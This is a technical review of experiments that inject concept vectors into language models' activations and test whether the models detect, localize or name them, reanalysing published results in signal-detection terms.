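Hahami and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that they might inject a thought while it read a particular sentence, injected one of ten concepts at the tokens of that sentence, and asked for a yes or no. Without an injection, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" was −3.96, so the model strongly preferred "no". They counted an injection as detected if it raised this difference above the baseline. By that measure, the model detected 97.3% of injections at the strongest setting in the earliest layer.

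Comparison with the control questions removed the apparent success. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average change in L for the detection question correlated at 0.999 with the average change for the control questions. The difference between the two changes, which is what the model's answer could reveal about the injection itself, averaged −0.01 logits, with a spread of 0.03. From the ninth layer upwards, the average effect reversed, and injections made "yes" slightly less likely for both kinds of question.

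The 97.3% also depends on where Hahami and colleagues put the cut-off. At the strongest setting, the injection raised L by 3.19 to an average of −0.77, so "no" would still have been the more likely answer in most cases. In signal detection terms, the researchers moved the cut-off to the baseline and found high apparent sensitivity, but they measured the model's general tendency to answer yes.

Victor Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, reached the same conclusion with Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and several smaller Llama and Qwen models. Godet added a vector for text in capital letters at the last token of the prompt and compared the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As the strength increased, L rose in much the same way for both questions, and the pattern across layers was the same. At one intermediate strength, the model answered yes to the detection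 question and no to the arithmetic question, so it would have passed a check that counted only answers.

Godet's explanation is that a disturbance makes the model less certain. L is typically around zero, so if it starts far below zero, almost any disturbance will tend to bring it closer to zero. Unlike a constant push towards "yes", this explanation predicts that the model's answers to questions with an obvious yes answer should move towards "no".

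Godet used only one control question and mainly one vector, and says the results have no bearing on larger models. A reader repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and 27B with vectors made by Lindsey's recipe. For some concepts, the curves for the detection and control questions rose together, but for others the answer to the detection question moved to "yes" at strengths where the curve for the control question was below its baseline.

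### Evidence from Gemma 3 and its training

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts, with 100 injections of each. At the best layer and a strength of 4, the assistant version reported an average of 38.2% of injections and had no false alarms. The base version said yes on about 40% of trials with or without an injection. Their hit rates are almost the same, but d′ is about zero for the base version and between 2.3 and 3.0 for the assistant version, depending on whether there were 100 or 1,000 control trials.

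The base model's hit rate was not above its false-alarm rate, as it would have been if injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. The assistant version's ability to discriminate therefore comes from its later training. Macar and colleagues looked for the stage responsible in OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers have published a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo said yes 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. After direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, false alarms fell to about zero and the hit rate was 9.8 points above the false-alarm rate.

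They then repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs of answers, changing one thing at a time. Ordinary DPO produced a difference of 14.4 points. Shuffling which answer in each pair was labelled better reduced the difference to 0.6, and training only on the better answers made it −13.5. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since training only on pairs about mathematics or code still produced some discrimination.

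The detection rate varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It did best on distinctive, concrete concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, and never detected irony or karma, whereas Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns. The average hit rate therefore combines very easy stimuli with impossible ones and doesn't describe a typical stimulus. The evidence probably varies much more on intervention trials than on control trials, so a d′ calculated from these averages will depend on the cut-off.

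Macar and colleagues also identified about 200 internal features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing is injected. Features in earlier layers respond to the injected vector and reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers held the gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Suppressing the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no measurable difference.

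If some concept vectors made the model report an injection merely because they pointed in a "yes" direction, reversing them should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one easily detected concept vector from another and injecting the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, the model reported an injection both times. This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but weaker evidence against Godet's explanation, since a disturbance that made the model less certain of its "no" could produce a "yes" in either direction.

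### Control questions in a vision-language model

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested Godet's explanation more directly by injecting both concept vectors and random vectors of the same length. They used the version of Gemma 3 27B that accepts images. They showed the model a plain grey image and had it fill in three fields: what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was.

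The model reported 44.7% of 150 injected concepts and had 3 false alarms in 972 control trials, which gives a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 1.4. It reported none of 150 random vectors, so a disturbance of that size was not enough to produce a "yes". Concept vectors also never changed a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. This last check has the same weakness as any check that counts answers. The random vectors are stronger evidence because they were tested on the detection question itself.

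The researchers chose the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, then tested the model on 100 new ones. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly, without claiming to see the concept in the image, fell from 38% to 33%. Reporting the best setting's score on the same trials used to choose it would therefore have inflated the result a little. Lindsey's 20% is probably a little inflated for the same reason.

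Five other vision-language models gave less convincing results. Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61.3% of concept injections and had no false alarms in 151 control trials, which gives a d′ of 3.0 for telling altered trials from unaltered ones. But it also reported 9.3% of random vectors, so its d′ for telling concepts from other disturbances of the same size is only 1.6. It named the injected concept in only 3.3% of trials, so a model can be good at detecting an injection but poor at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* argues that this separation between detection and identification is general.

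Control trials have to match intervention trials in everything except the injection. InternVL3.5 8B, for example, had no false alarms on the grey image, but it reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 control trials with pictures of objects, often naming an association, such as "ripe" for a picture of an apple. Someone who used only the grey image for control trials and pictures for intervention trials would have mistaken the model's reaction to pictures for almost perfect detection of injections.

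Wording had a large effect even on Gemma. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about the injected thought before asking what was in the image, the hit rate fell from 44.7% to zero. It was also zero with Lindsey's introduction, adapted to mention the image. Adding a "yes"-promoting vector in a later layer had different effects on these two failures, though both could look like insensitivity. With the reordered questions, the model then reported 80% of injections and named the concept about as often as with the best prompt, with one false alarm on 12 control images. With Lindsey's introduction, it said yes on 39% of trials but rarely named the concept correctly, and often claimed to see the concept in the image instead. With the researchers' standard prompt, the same vector mostly produced false alarms, on 83% of control trials.

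### Asking after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording was fixed in advance. They then switched the steering off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. Because the wording was fixed, the model could not infer the answer from odd text of its own, and because the steering was off, the vector was no longer acting on its output. Any information about the injection had to come from the intermediate results that a language model stores for each token and uses when it processes later tokens.

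The researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from the model instead of sampling answers, and averaged it over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. Without extra information in the prompt, the average probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the model hardly distinguished the two cases. When the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, the average rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

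Their control questions included some with an obvious yes answer and some with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. These test both versions of the yes-bias objection. The change from 0.8% to 39.9% is about +4.4 in logits. If the injection had added that much to every question, a question that started at 50% would have risen to about 99%. But the unsettled questions, which started near 50% on average, rose by at most 8 points. If the injection had instead pulled every answer towards 50% by shrinking its logit by the same proportion, a question that started at 99.9% would have fallen to about 64%. But the questions with an obvious yes answer moved by less than 0.2 points.

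These calculations are approximate because they treat averages as if they were single questions, but the gaps are large. Neither a constant push towards "yes" nor a uniform loss of certainty can explain the result in this model.

Injections could still bias the answers in a more complicated way. The researchers also asked about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. These questions have definite answers that the model doesn't reliably know, and injections raised "yes" on them by up to 25.8 points. The largest increase on the detection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts injections affected the misconception questions more than the detection question. Injections may therefore have their strongest effects where the model is unsure, and a model is probably unsure about its own internal states.

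Even an unbiased yes may mean only that the model has registered something unusual, not the specific alteration it was asked about. In one set of prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights, although they had steered its activations as before. Overall, it did no worse than with the true description. They also discuss an objection by Shashwat Singh and colleagues, who found that models that report injections can't reliably tell them apart from matched changes to the input text.

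### The results as sensitivity and criterion

The next table converts the main results to d′ and c. Results with no false alarms use the log-linear correction. Where the number of control trials is unknown, the table gives a range, calculated for 100 to 1,000 trials.

| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, standard question (Lindsey) | 20% | 0% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
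| Claude Opus 4.1, "anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base version (Macar and colleagues) | 40–42% | 42.3% | about 0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant version, strength 4 | 38.2% | 0% | 2.3–3.0 | 1.4–1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B with images (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 44.7% | 0.3% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, no document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
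| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with document | 73% | 97% | −1.3 | −1.2 |

The hit rates for four of these conditions are close to 40%, yet d′ ranges from about zero to perhaps 3. Most of the assistant models are also very cautious. An observer with a d′ of 2.6 and no preference for either answer would report about 90% of injections and falsely report one on about 10% of control trials. Gemma reported 44.7% of injections, so its low hit rate is largely due to caution.

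A negative d′, as in the last row, means the model said yes less often after an injection than without one. Its answers still contain information about the injection, but a yes is evidence against an injection. The hit rate for Llama is calculated from the reported accuracy of 37.9%, which is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate.

Readers can't use the table to rank the models, because the studies used different intervention strengths, concepts and scoring rules. Comparisons within a study are safer, and two of these comparisons involve attempts to get a model to report more of what it can detect.

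### Removing refusal: mostly a change of criterion

Macar and colleagues found the direction linked to refusal by comparing Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They tested the model with this direction removed at a steering strength of 2, because it lost coherence when steered more strongly. Hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers attribute this to the loss of a trained habit of denying thoughts.

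After the change, z(H) is 0.35 and z(FA) is −1.45, so d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.55. There were no false alarms before the change, so the earlier values depend on the number of control trials, which Macar and colleagues don't report. It was probably not 100, since the altered model's false alarm rate of 7.3% isn't a whole number of trials out of 100. If all versions of Gemma had the same number of control trials, only 300 and 1,000 of the round numbers 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 fit both this rate and the base model's 42.3%. With 300, there would have been 22 false alarms for the altered model and 127 for the base model. This is a guess from rounding, so the table shows several possibilities.

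| Control trials assumed | d′ before | c before | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.91 | +0.47 | −1.36 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 2.09 | +0.11 | −1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.26 | −0.25 | −1.71 |

The criterion falls by well over 1 in every row, so removing refusal made the model more ready to say yes. It is unclear whether the model's sensitivity (d′) went up, went down or stayed about the same.

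If the original model's cut-off had been loosened until its false-alarm rate matched the altered model's 7.3%, it would have reported 46% of injections with a d′ of 1.34, 60% with a d′ of 1.70, and 73% with a d′ of 2.05. The altered model reported 63.8%. A change of cut-off alone could therefore explain most or all of the improvement.

The paper's abstract says the improvement came without a meaningful increase in false alarms. But the 7.3-point increase matters more than it appears to next to 53 points, because near zero a few percentage points correspond to a large movement of the cut-off. When the original observer is so cautious, the hit rate is very sensitive to that movement.

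Removing refusal also increased hits minus false alarms in four other models, but this doesn't settle the question because Macar and colleagues used only ten control trials for each setting in those models. An observer with a false-alarm rate of 25% would still have a 6% chance of giving no false alarms in ten trials.

They also tried to counteract denial through training. In one condition, the preferred answers said that the model had something that played the role of an internal state, and the rejected answers denied it. This raised hits in all five models tested and kept false alarms near zero. Training the models to sound emotional also raised the yes-rate, but false alarms rose steeply too. The effect of the emotional training is clearly a change of criterion. The effect of training against denial could be a gain in sensitivity or a smaller change of criterion, because a cautious model's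 cut-off can loosen a good deal before false alarms become frequent enough to notice.

The largest improvement came from a single vector that Macar and colleagues trained on 400 concepts and then left on permanently. It increased detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. It didn't make the model better at detecting interference in general. In a separate test, the researchers inserted text into the model's output and asked whether the model had written it. With the vector on, correct reports of planted text fell from 36.3% to 16.1%, and false alarms fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9, and the model's criterion for reporting planted text became stricter.

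### An information document: a change in sensitivity

The document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had a different effect from removing refusal. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, which corresponds to a drop in the cut-off from 2.88 to 2.41. The lower cut-off alone would have raised the hit rate from 0.3% to about 1.1%, but the hit rate rose to 39.9%, and d′ rose from 0.1 to 2.2.

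Here the false-alarm rate is above zero both times, and the researchers read it from the model's probabilities rather than from a few sampled answers, so the result doesn't depend on a correction. The gap between altered and unaltered conversations, measured in logits, grew from about 0.4 to 4.4, which leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the evidence is Gaussian.

The document made the model's answers more sensitive to the injection, perhaps by letting more of the evidence already inside the model reach the output rather than by adding new information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the final layer. Signals of the injection emerged from about the 48th of the model's 64 layers and weakened sharply in the last two or three. The model therefore already contained some evidence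 of the injection when its answers showed almost none.

The model could also score well without accurate information about the intervention. The researchers combined four descriptions of the intervention with five different documents, or no document, to make 24 prompts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections. When the prompt accurately described the injection, balanced accuracy ranged from 42% to 70% and was highest with the explanatory document. It was 84% when the prompt included the same document but wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning. It was also 84% when the researchers used a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the explanation with imitation Latin filler. A model could answer the vague question by finding which concept was most active, without detecting that anyone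 had put it there.

The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Without it, the model's hit rate was about 50 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With it, the model said yes on 97% of control trials and about 73% of trials with an injection. Similarly, when the document was a poetic text about attention, the Qwen model's probability of saying yes without an injection rose to 47%, and an injection lowered it. A text that leads one model to use its evidence can just make another more likely to say yes.

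### Telling the model how often to expect an injection

Lindsey's prompt states that half of the trials contain an injection. In experiments on people, this is a standard way to move the criterion. If a share p of trials contains a stimulus and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion in the equal-variance model is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With p at 50%, c should be zero. With p at 20%, an observer with a d′ of 2 should raise c to about 0.7. Hits would then fall from 84% to 62%, and false alarms from 16% to 5%.

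Claude Opus 4.1's d′ and c were both about 1.7. With that d′, a c of 1.7 would be the best choice if only about 5% of trials contained an injection, so the model didn't respond like an observer who expected one half the time. It may have discounted the prompt, or its training may have led it to treat falsely reporting an injection as much worse than missing one.

Macar and colleagues tried to make the models more cautious with a "skeptical" prompt, which told them to be conservative and gave the injection rate as 20% when it was 50%. Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3 235B still detected a moderate share of injections without false alarms. Since the standard prompt had already produced no false alarms, greater caution could only lower the hit rate. Two other prompts produced more false alarms and fewer hits in both models, which means lower sensitivity wherever the cut-off for answering yes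 lies. One gave hints about what an injection might be like, and the other asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without explaining the experiment.

False alarms can also depend on details unrelated to expectations. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt. Some numbers outside that range reliably caused false reports. For example, "Trial 30" led Gemma to report detecting apples. The 0% false-alarm rate therefore applies to a narrow set of prompts.

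Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added one sentence to their standard prompt, saying that most trials were controls. Gemma's hit rate fell from 44.7% to 26.0%. If the sentence changed only the model's criterion, the criterion rose by about 0.5, and the false-alarm rate should have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.06%. At that rate, repeating all 972 control trials would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, too few to show whether the model had become more cautious or less sensitive. Telling the model that injections were very common would be a better test, because it should produce enough false alarms to count.

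## Forced-choice experiments: which item was altered, and what was injected

An injection that makes a model more likely to say "yes" can look like detection in a yes/no experiment. Asking the model which item was altered avoids this problem. Suppose a model reads ten numbered sentences, and the researcher injects a concept into one of them and asks which. The number with the highest logit counts as the model's choice. The logit of "yes" doesn't affect that choice, and neither does adding the same amount to all ten logits.

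The model may also be biased toward the first or last sentence, the token "1", or a sentence whose wording stands out. To counterbalance these biases, researchers keep the sentences and their order fixed and inject the same vector into each sentence in turn. With ten sentences, a model that always answers "3" is then right one time in ten, which is the rate expected by chance.

Counterbalancing stops a fixed preference for one position from raising the score above chance, but the preference can still lower the score. An observer with a d′ of 1.35 and no preference chooses correctly between two items 83% of the time. If it favours the first item by 1.5 units of evidence, it is correct on 98% of trials when the altered item comes first and 46% when it comes second. The average is 72%, which would convert to a d′ of 0.8.

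Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, measured how much the labels matter. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and labelled the positions with digits, letters or number words, either in the usual order or shuffled. The model could also answer "none", so this was not a pure forced choice. These are the results for digits:

| Model | Correct position, ordered | Correct "none", ordered | Correct position, shuffled | Correct "none", shuffled |
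|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 97% | 44% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 93% | 62% | 90% |

Shuffling the digits halved Llama's accuracy and made it report a position on 87% of trials when nothing had been injected. Replacing ordered digits with letters lowered its accuracy from 72% to 46%, but raised Qwen's from 48% to 62%. Every score stayed above 10%, so the models weren't relying only on a fixed link between label and position. But a score measured with one set of labels still depends partly on those labels.

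### Finding the altered sentence

*Introspection via localization* (Godet, 2025) introduced the sentence task, using five sentences. Gemma 3 27B identified the altered sentence in 98% of 50 choices when the injection was at the 18th of its 62 layers.

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", from a pool of 100. In the prompt, they explained that they could inject thoughts and asked where the thought was. They then started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and compared the next-token logits for the numbers 1 to 10.

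The experiment covered ten concepts at 11 layers and seven strengths, with 50 sets of sentences for each combination. Each set gave ten choices, one for each position, so there were 5,000 choices for each pairing of layer and strength. Across all 77 pairings, that makes 385,000 choices, half the 770,000 forward passes the paper reports.

Accuracy was highest, at 88%, at layer 2 (counting from zero) with a strength of 5. At layer 3 and the same strength it was 76%, and from layer 11 onwards it was at or below the 10% expected by chance. Some concepts were much easier than others. With the vector for "origami" at layer 0 and a strength of only 2, the model made no errors.

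### Choosing the stronger injection

In their second task, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so each sentence received the stronger injection once.

The researchers also measured the model's preference, the logit of "1" minus the logit of "2", without an injection and subtracted this baseline from the preference measured with injections. If the model normally favours "1" by 2 logits, the difference must rise above 2 to count as a choice of the first sentence. This removes a constant preference, but a "correct" trial then means only that the injections moved the logits in the right direction, even if the model would still have given the wrong number. A similar adjustment produced the misleading 97.3% in the yes/no task. It is safer here,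 because a general shift towards "1" favours the right answer in one trial of each swapped pair and the wrong answer in the other.

The experiment covered 15 layers, four pairs of strengths, ten concepts and 30 pairs of sentences, for a total of 36,000 forward passes including the swaps. The best score was 83%, at layer 3, for strengths of 3 and 7. Layers 15 to 30 averaged 47%, where chance was 50%.

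At layer 3, the model scored only 73% for strengths of 2 and 6. Weber's law predicts that this pair should be easier than 3 and 7, because the ratio between the strengths is larger. The matched-filter theory, in which sensitivity grows in proportion to strength, predicts that the two pairs should be equally easy, because both differ by 4. The result fits neither prediction. Finding one sentence in ten with 76% accuracy at a strength of 5 takes a d′ of about 2.3, or 0.46 per unit of strength. The matched-filter theory therefore predicts about 90% correct for a difference of 4 units, which is too high, though the two tasks used different prompts.

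The best scores convert to a d′ of about 2.9 for finding the altered sentence and 1.35 for choosing the stronger injection. The first measures how well the model distinguished an injection from none, and the second how well it distinguished a strength of 7 from a strength of 3, so the difference doesn't show that the model is better at one task than the other. Each score comes from the best cell of a large grid (77 and 60 cells, respectively). Luck probably inflated them little, because the model made many choices in each cell, but they are far from typical. In a later study of the same model with a different grid, the model found the altered sentence 16.8% of the time on average across all layers and strengths, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

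### What a correct choice requires

High accuracy on the sentence task shows that information about the injection reached the answer, but not that the model recognised the information as a change to its own activations. Godet goes further, arguing that there is "no way to fake high accuracy" on the task and that success must mean the model can introspect.

Regardless of how cautious the model is, the task is also easier than yes/no detection because the nine unaltered sentences give it examples of normal activations, and it only has to find the sentence that differs. A d′ of 2.9 for localization therefore doesn't imply a d′ of 2.9 for detecting an injection in a single sentence.

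To find where the model's answer comes from, Hahami and colleagues examined its attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. They injected into one of five sentences at layer 2 and compared attention with and without the injection. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The answer formed more slowly, and when they read the model's choice at intermediate layers with the logit lens, accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They conclude that a late injection fails because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because the disturbance fades as it passes through the model.

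Relative injection strength may explain part of the layer effect. Hahami and colleagues gave every vector the same length, but the residual stream usually grows longer with depth, so the same length of vector disturbs a later layer relatively less. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided this problem by setting the vector to four times the typical length of the stream at each layer. The base version of OLMo 3 32B then found the altered sentence among nine on 89.6% of trials with an injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. Early injections were therefore easier to locate even at the same relative strength.

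A model may be able to give the right answer just by attending to an unusual position. Zou and colleagues found one or two attention heads in each of their three models that largely determined which position the model reported. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers injected a concept at one position but redirected the heads' attention to another, the models most often reported the position the heads had been redirected to. A separate group of heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and resetting them could suppress the report even when information about the location was available.

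To test how easy that information is to extract, Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the altered sentence's number from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right on 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were at chance. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model saw none. Before any training, when the model's weights were random, the probe still scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels. The architecture alone can therefore carry some information about the location to later tokens, but the model has to learn to use it during training.

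Their base model could localize injections well despite having no assistant training. In yes/no experiments, the base version of Gemma 3 27B could not tell injection trials from control trials. The models and tasks differ, but failing to answer yes or no correctly doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the information.

Changing the question is one way to test what the model is responding to. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", the model's accuracy at picking the injected sentence fell to chance. This counts against the idea that an injection makes the model choose that sentence whatever the question. But a reader who repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B found that the model picked out the injected sentence at least as well when asked about abstractness as when asked about injected thoughts. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made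 the sentence's meaning more abstract, and the model could have succeeded by noticing which sentence was oddly abstract.

Zou and colleagues tried two other controls. Accuracy was low when they put the concept word itself at one position without injecting anything, so ordinary differences in wording don't explain their results. Accuracy fell below chance when they injected random vectors of the same length, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the results either. However, they had chosen the layer and strength to suit concept vectors, and a model that answered "none" to random vectors could score below 10% even if it was able to locate them.

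The remaining possibility is that models detect anomalies in general. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compared injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. When Llama 3.1 70B could answer only that there was an injection or that there was nothing, it often labelled these prompts as injections. When it could also answer that the text had been manipulated, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two manipulations and mostly answered that neither had occurred.

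A stricter control for the sentence task would word one sentence oddly, inject a vector into another, and ask the model which one had changed internally. A model that responds to any anomaly should often choose the oddly worded sentence, especially when the injection is weak, while one with more specific information should ignore the odd wording.

### Training models on the sentence task

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models to find the altered sentence among ten. In each example, they injected a concept at a random strength and trained the model to complete "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" with the right number. Training ran for three epochs of 1,000 examples each, and the tests used 50 new concepts. The table gives results for models trained with concept vectors at random layers, averaged over all the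 layers and strengths tested.

| Llama model | Sentence found, before | Sentence found, after | Stronger injection chosen, before | Stronger injection chosen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

The smallest model improved most at finding the sentence. Training with injections at only one layer raised its score to 28.2%, while training with random noise vectors instead of concept vectors raised it to only 14.9%. What it learned therefore carried over to new concepts but depended heavily on the kind of vector. The researchers chose the best epoch for each condition, which may inflate the gains slightly.

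Evidence for transfer to the strength task is much weaker. Hahami, Sinha and Jain highlight a rise from 30.2% to 52.2% for the smallest model, in a variant where it also learned to name the concept. But chance is 50%, and because the strengths were swapped, a model that always answers "1" also scores 50%. The trained model's average of 52.2% (d′ = 0.08) is therefore close to guessing. The earlier 30.2% (d′ = −0.73, taken at face value) means that the model usually chose the weaker injection, or that something went wrong in the scoring. In its best combination of layer and strength, the trained model reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training, so there may be transfer under some conditions.

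The results for noise vectors also conflict within the paper. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one table gives 16.8% for finding the sentence and 44.1% for choosing the stronger injection, the same scores as the untrained model. Another table gives 10.0% for both tasks.

The paper's main text and appendix draw opposite conclusions from the yes-bias control. Both report a correlation of 0.999 between the change in the detection answer and the change in the control answer. The main text concludes that injections push the model towards "yes" whatever the question, while the appendix concludes that the model's "yes" reflects "genuine sensitivity" rather than a general bias.

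The main text's interpretation fits its data. The plotted points lie on the line where the detection and control answers change by the same amount. A high correlation alone would not show this, because the two could correlate even if the detection answer moved ten times as far. The average difference between the two changes was −0.006 logits. The appendix reports the same number for the control question alone, and for a different set of layers and strengths, so it probably mislabels the result.

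### Naming the injected concept

Naming an injected concept is also a choice among alternatives, but the model has thousands to choose from and can very strongly prefer some words over others. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

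Their first experiment followed Lindsey's design. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and named the concept on 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama reported up to 31.7% of injections and named the concept on up to 12.9% of trials. Neither model had a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%, respectively.

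These rates don't fit the ideal observer that compares its activations with a template for every concept. If that observer reported 32% of injections with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would name the right concept in about 97% of its reports, because a template that passes such a strict cut-off is nearly always the right one. At its best layer, Llama named the right concept in only 41% of its reports.

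When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even without steering, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Llama gives it 0.01%, so a general bias toward the word doesn't explain Llama's guesses. Qwen's wrong guesses other than "apple" were still more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

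Lederman and Mahowald observe that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concepts, and take this as evidence that detection doesn't depend on content. But their scoring partly guarantees this result, because they told the grading model to accept anything "in the same semantic neighborhood", such as "cold" for "snow", and to mark only clearly unrelated guesses as wrong. This leniency also raises the naming rates. The dominance of "apple" among the guesses is better evidence, though a model with some information about the concept might still say "apple" if it were biased strongly enough toward that word.

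Lederman and Mahowald also checked for a yes-bias specific to this kind of prompt by asking each steered model whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered model said yes about as often as when asked about itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection. At the layers where the two rates differed, they first concluded that the model had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that conclusion after finding that longer prompts about the model itself also made it report injections less often.

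In the second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, for example "Bread." This raised detection by at most 11.4 percentage points in Qwen and correct naming by up to 17.7. They infer that detection and naming have separate mechanisms. But the visible word was always the right answer, so the model could have named more concepts correctly by repeating it. Using the wrong word on some trials would distinguish whether the model identified concepts better or only repeated the word.

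In the third experiment, steering of Qwen stopped at the end of the prompt instead of continuing while the model answered. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers. Much of the naming for those injections therefore depended on the vector still acting while the model answered. For injections in layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept.

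The fourth experiment measured how many words into its answer Qwen made its guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. This fits the idea that continued steering gradually overcomes the default guess, but the model might also take longer to identify a less familiar concept.

Asking about a named concept avoids the preference for "apple". *Introspection or entropy?* describes such a test on 14 open models. For instance, the researcher injected either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more inclined to say yes when the concepts matched. This supports the view that models can detect an injection without identifying its concept, although averaging over seven layers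 and five strengths could hide an effect that occurs in only a few of them.

### Supplying the "yes" in advance

Researchers can also make a model name a concept on every trial. Macar and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and counted how often the model continued with the right word. They call this the forced identification rate. It separates the ability to name a concept from the willingness to report one, but it can't measure detection, because the researchers wrote the part of the answer that claims to detect a thought.

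The model can also name the concept correctly without noticing anything. Steering with a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, and the prefilled sentence ends where a concept word should follow. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this "concept leakage". The relevant baseline is how often the model names the same concept after the same opening without an injection. That rate could be high for a default answer such as "apple".

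In Gemma 3 27B, detection was best for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving towards the late layers, where a vector affects the next word more directly. Holding the "gate" features at their normal level cut detection by about three quarters but lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name many concepts that it would no longer have reported.

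The sentence task uses a similar opening, so its scores don't measure false alarms. Godet suggests that models that localize injections well may also detect them in yes/no experiments but be biased against reporting them. But the same model would also pick a sentence if none had been altered, and the task would not count that as an error.

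## Varying the strength: psychometric functions, lapses and ceilings

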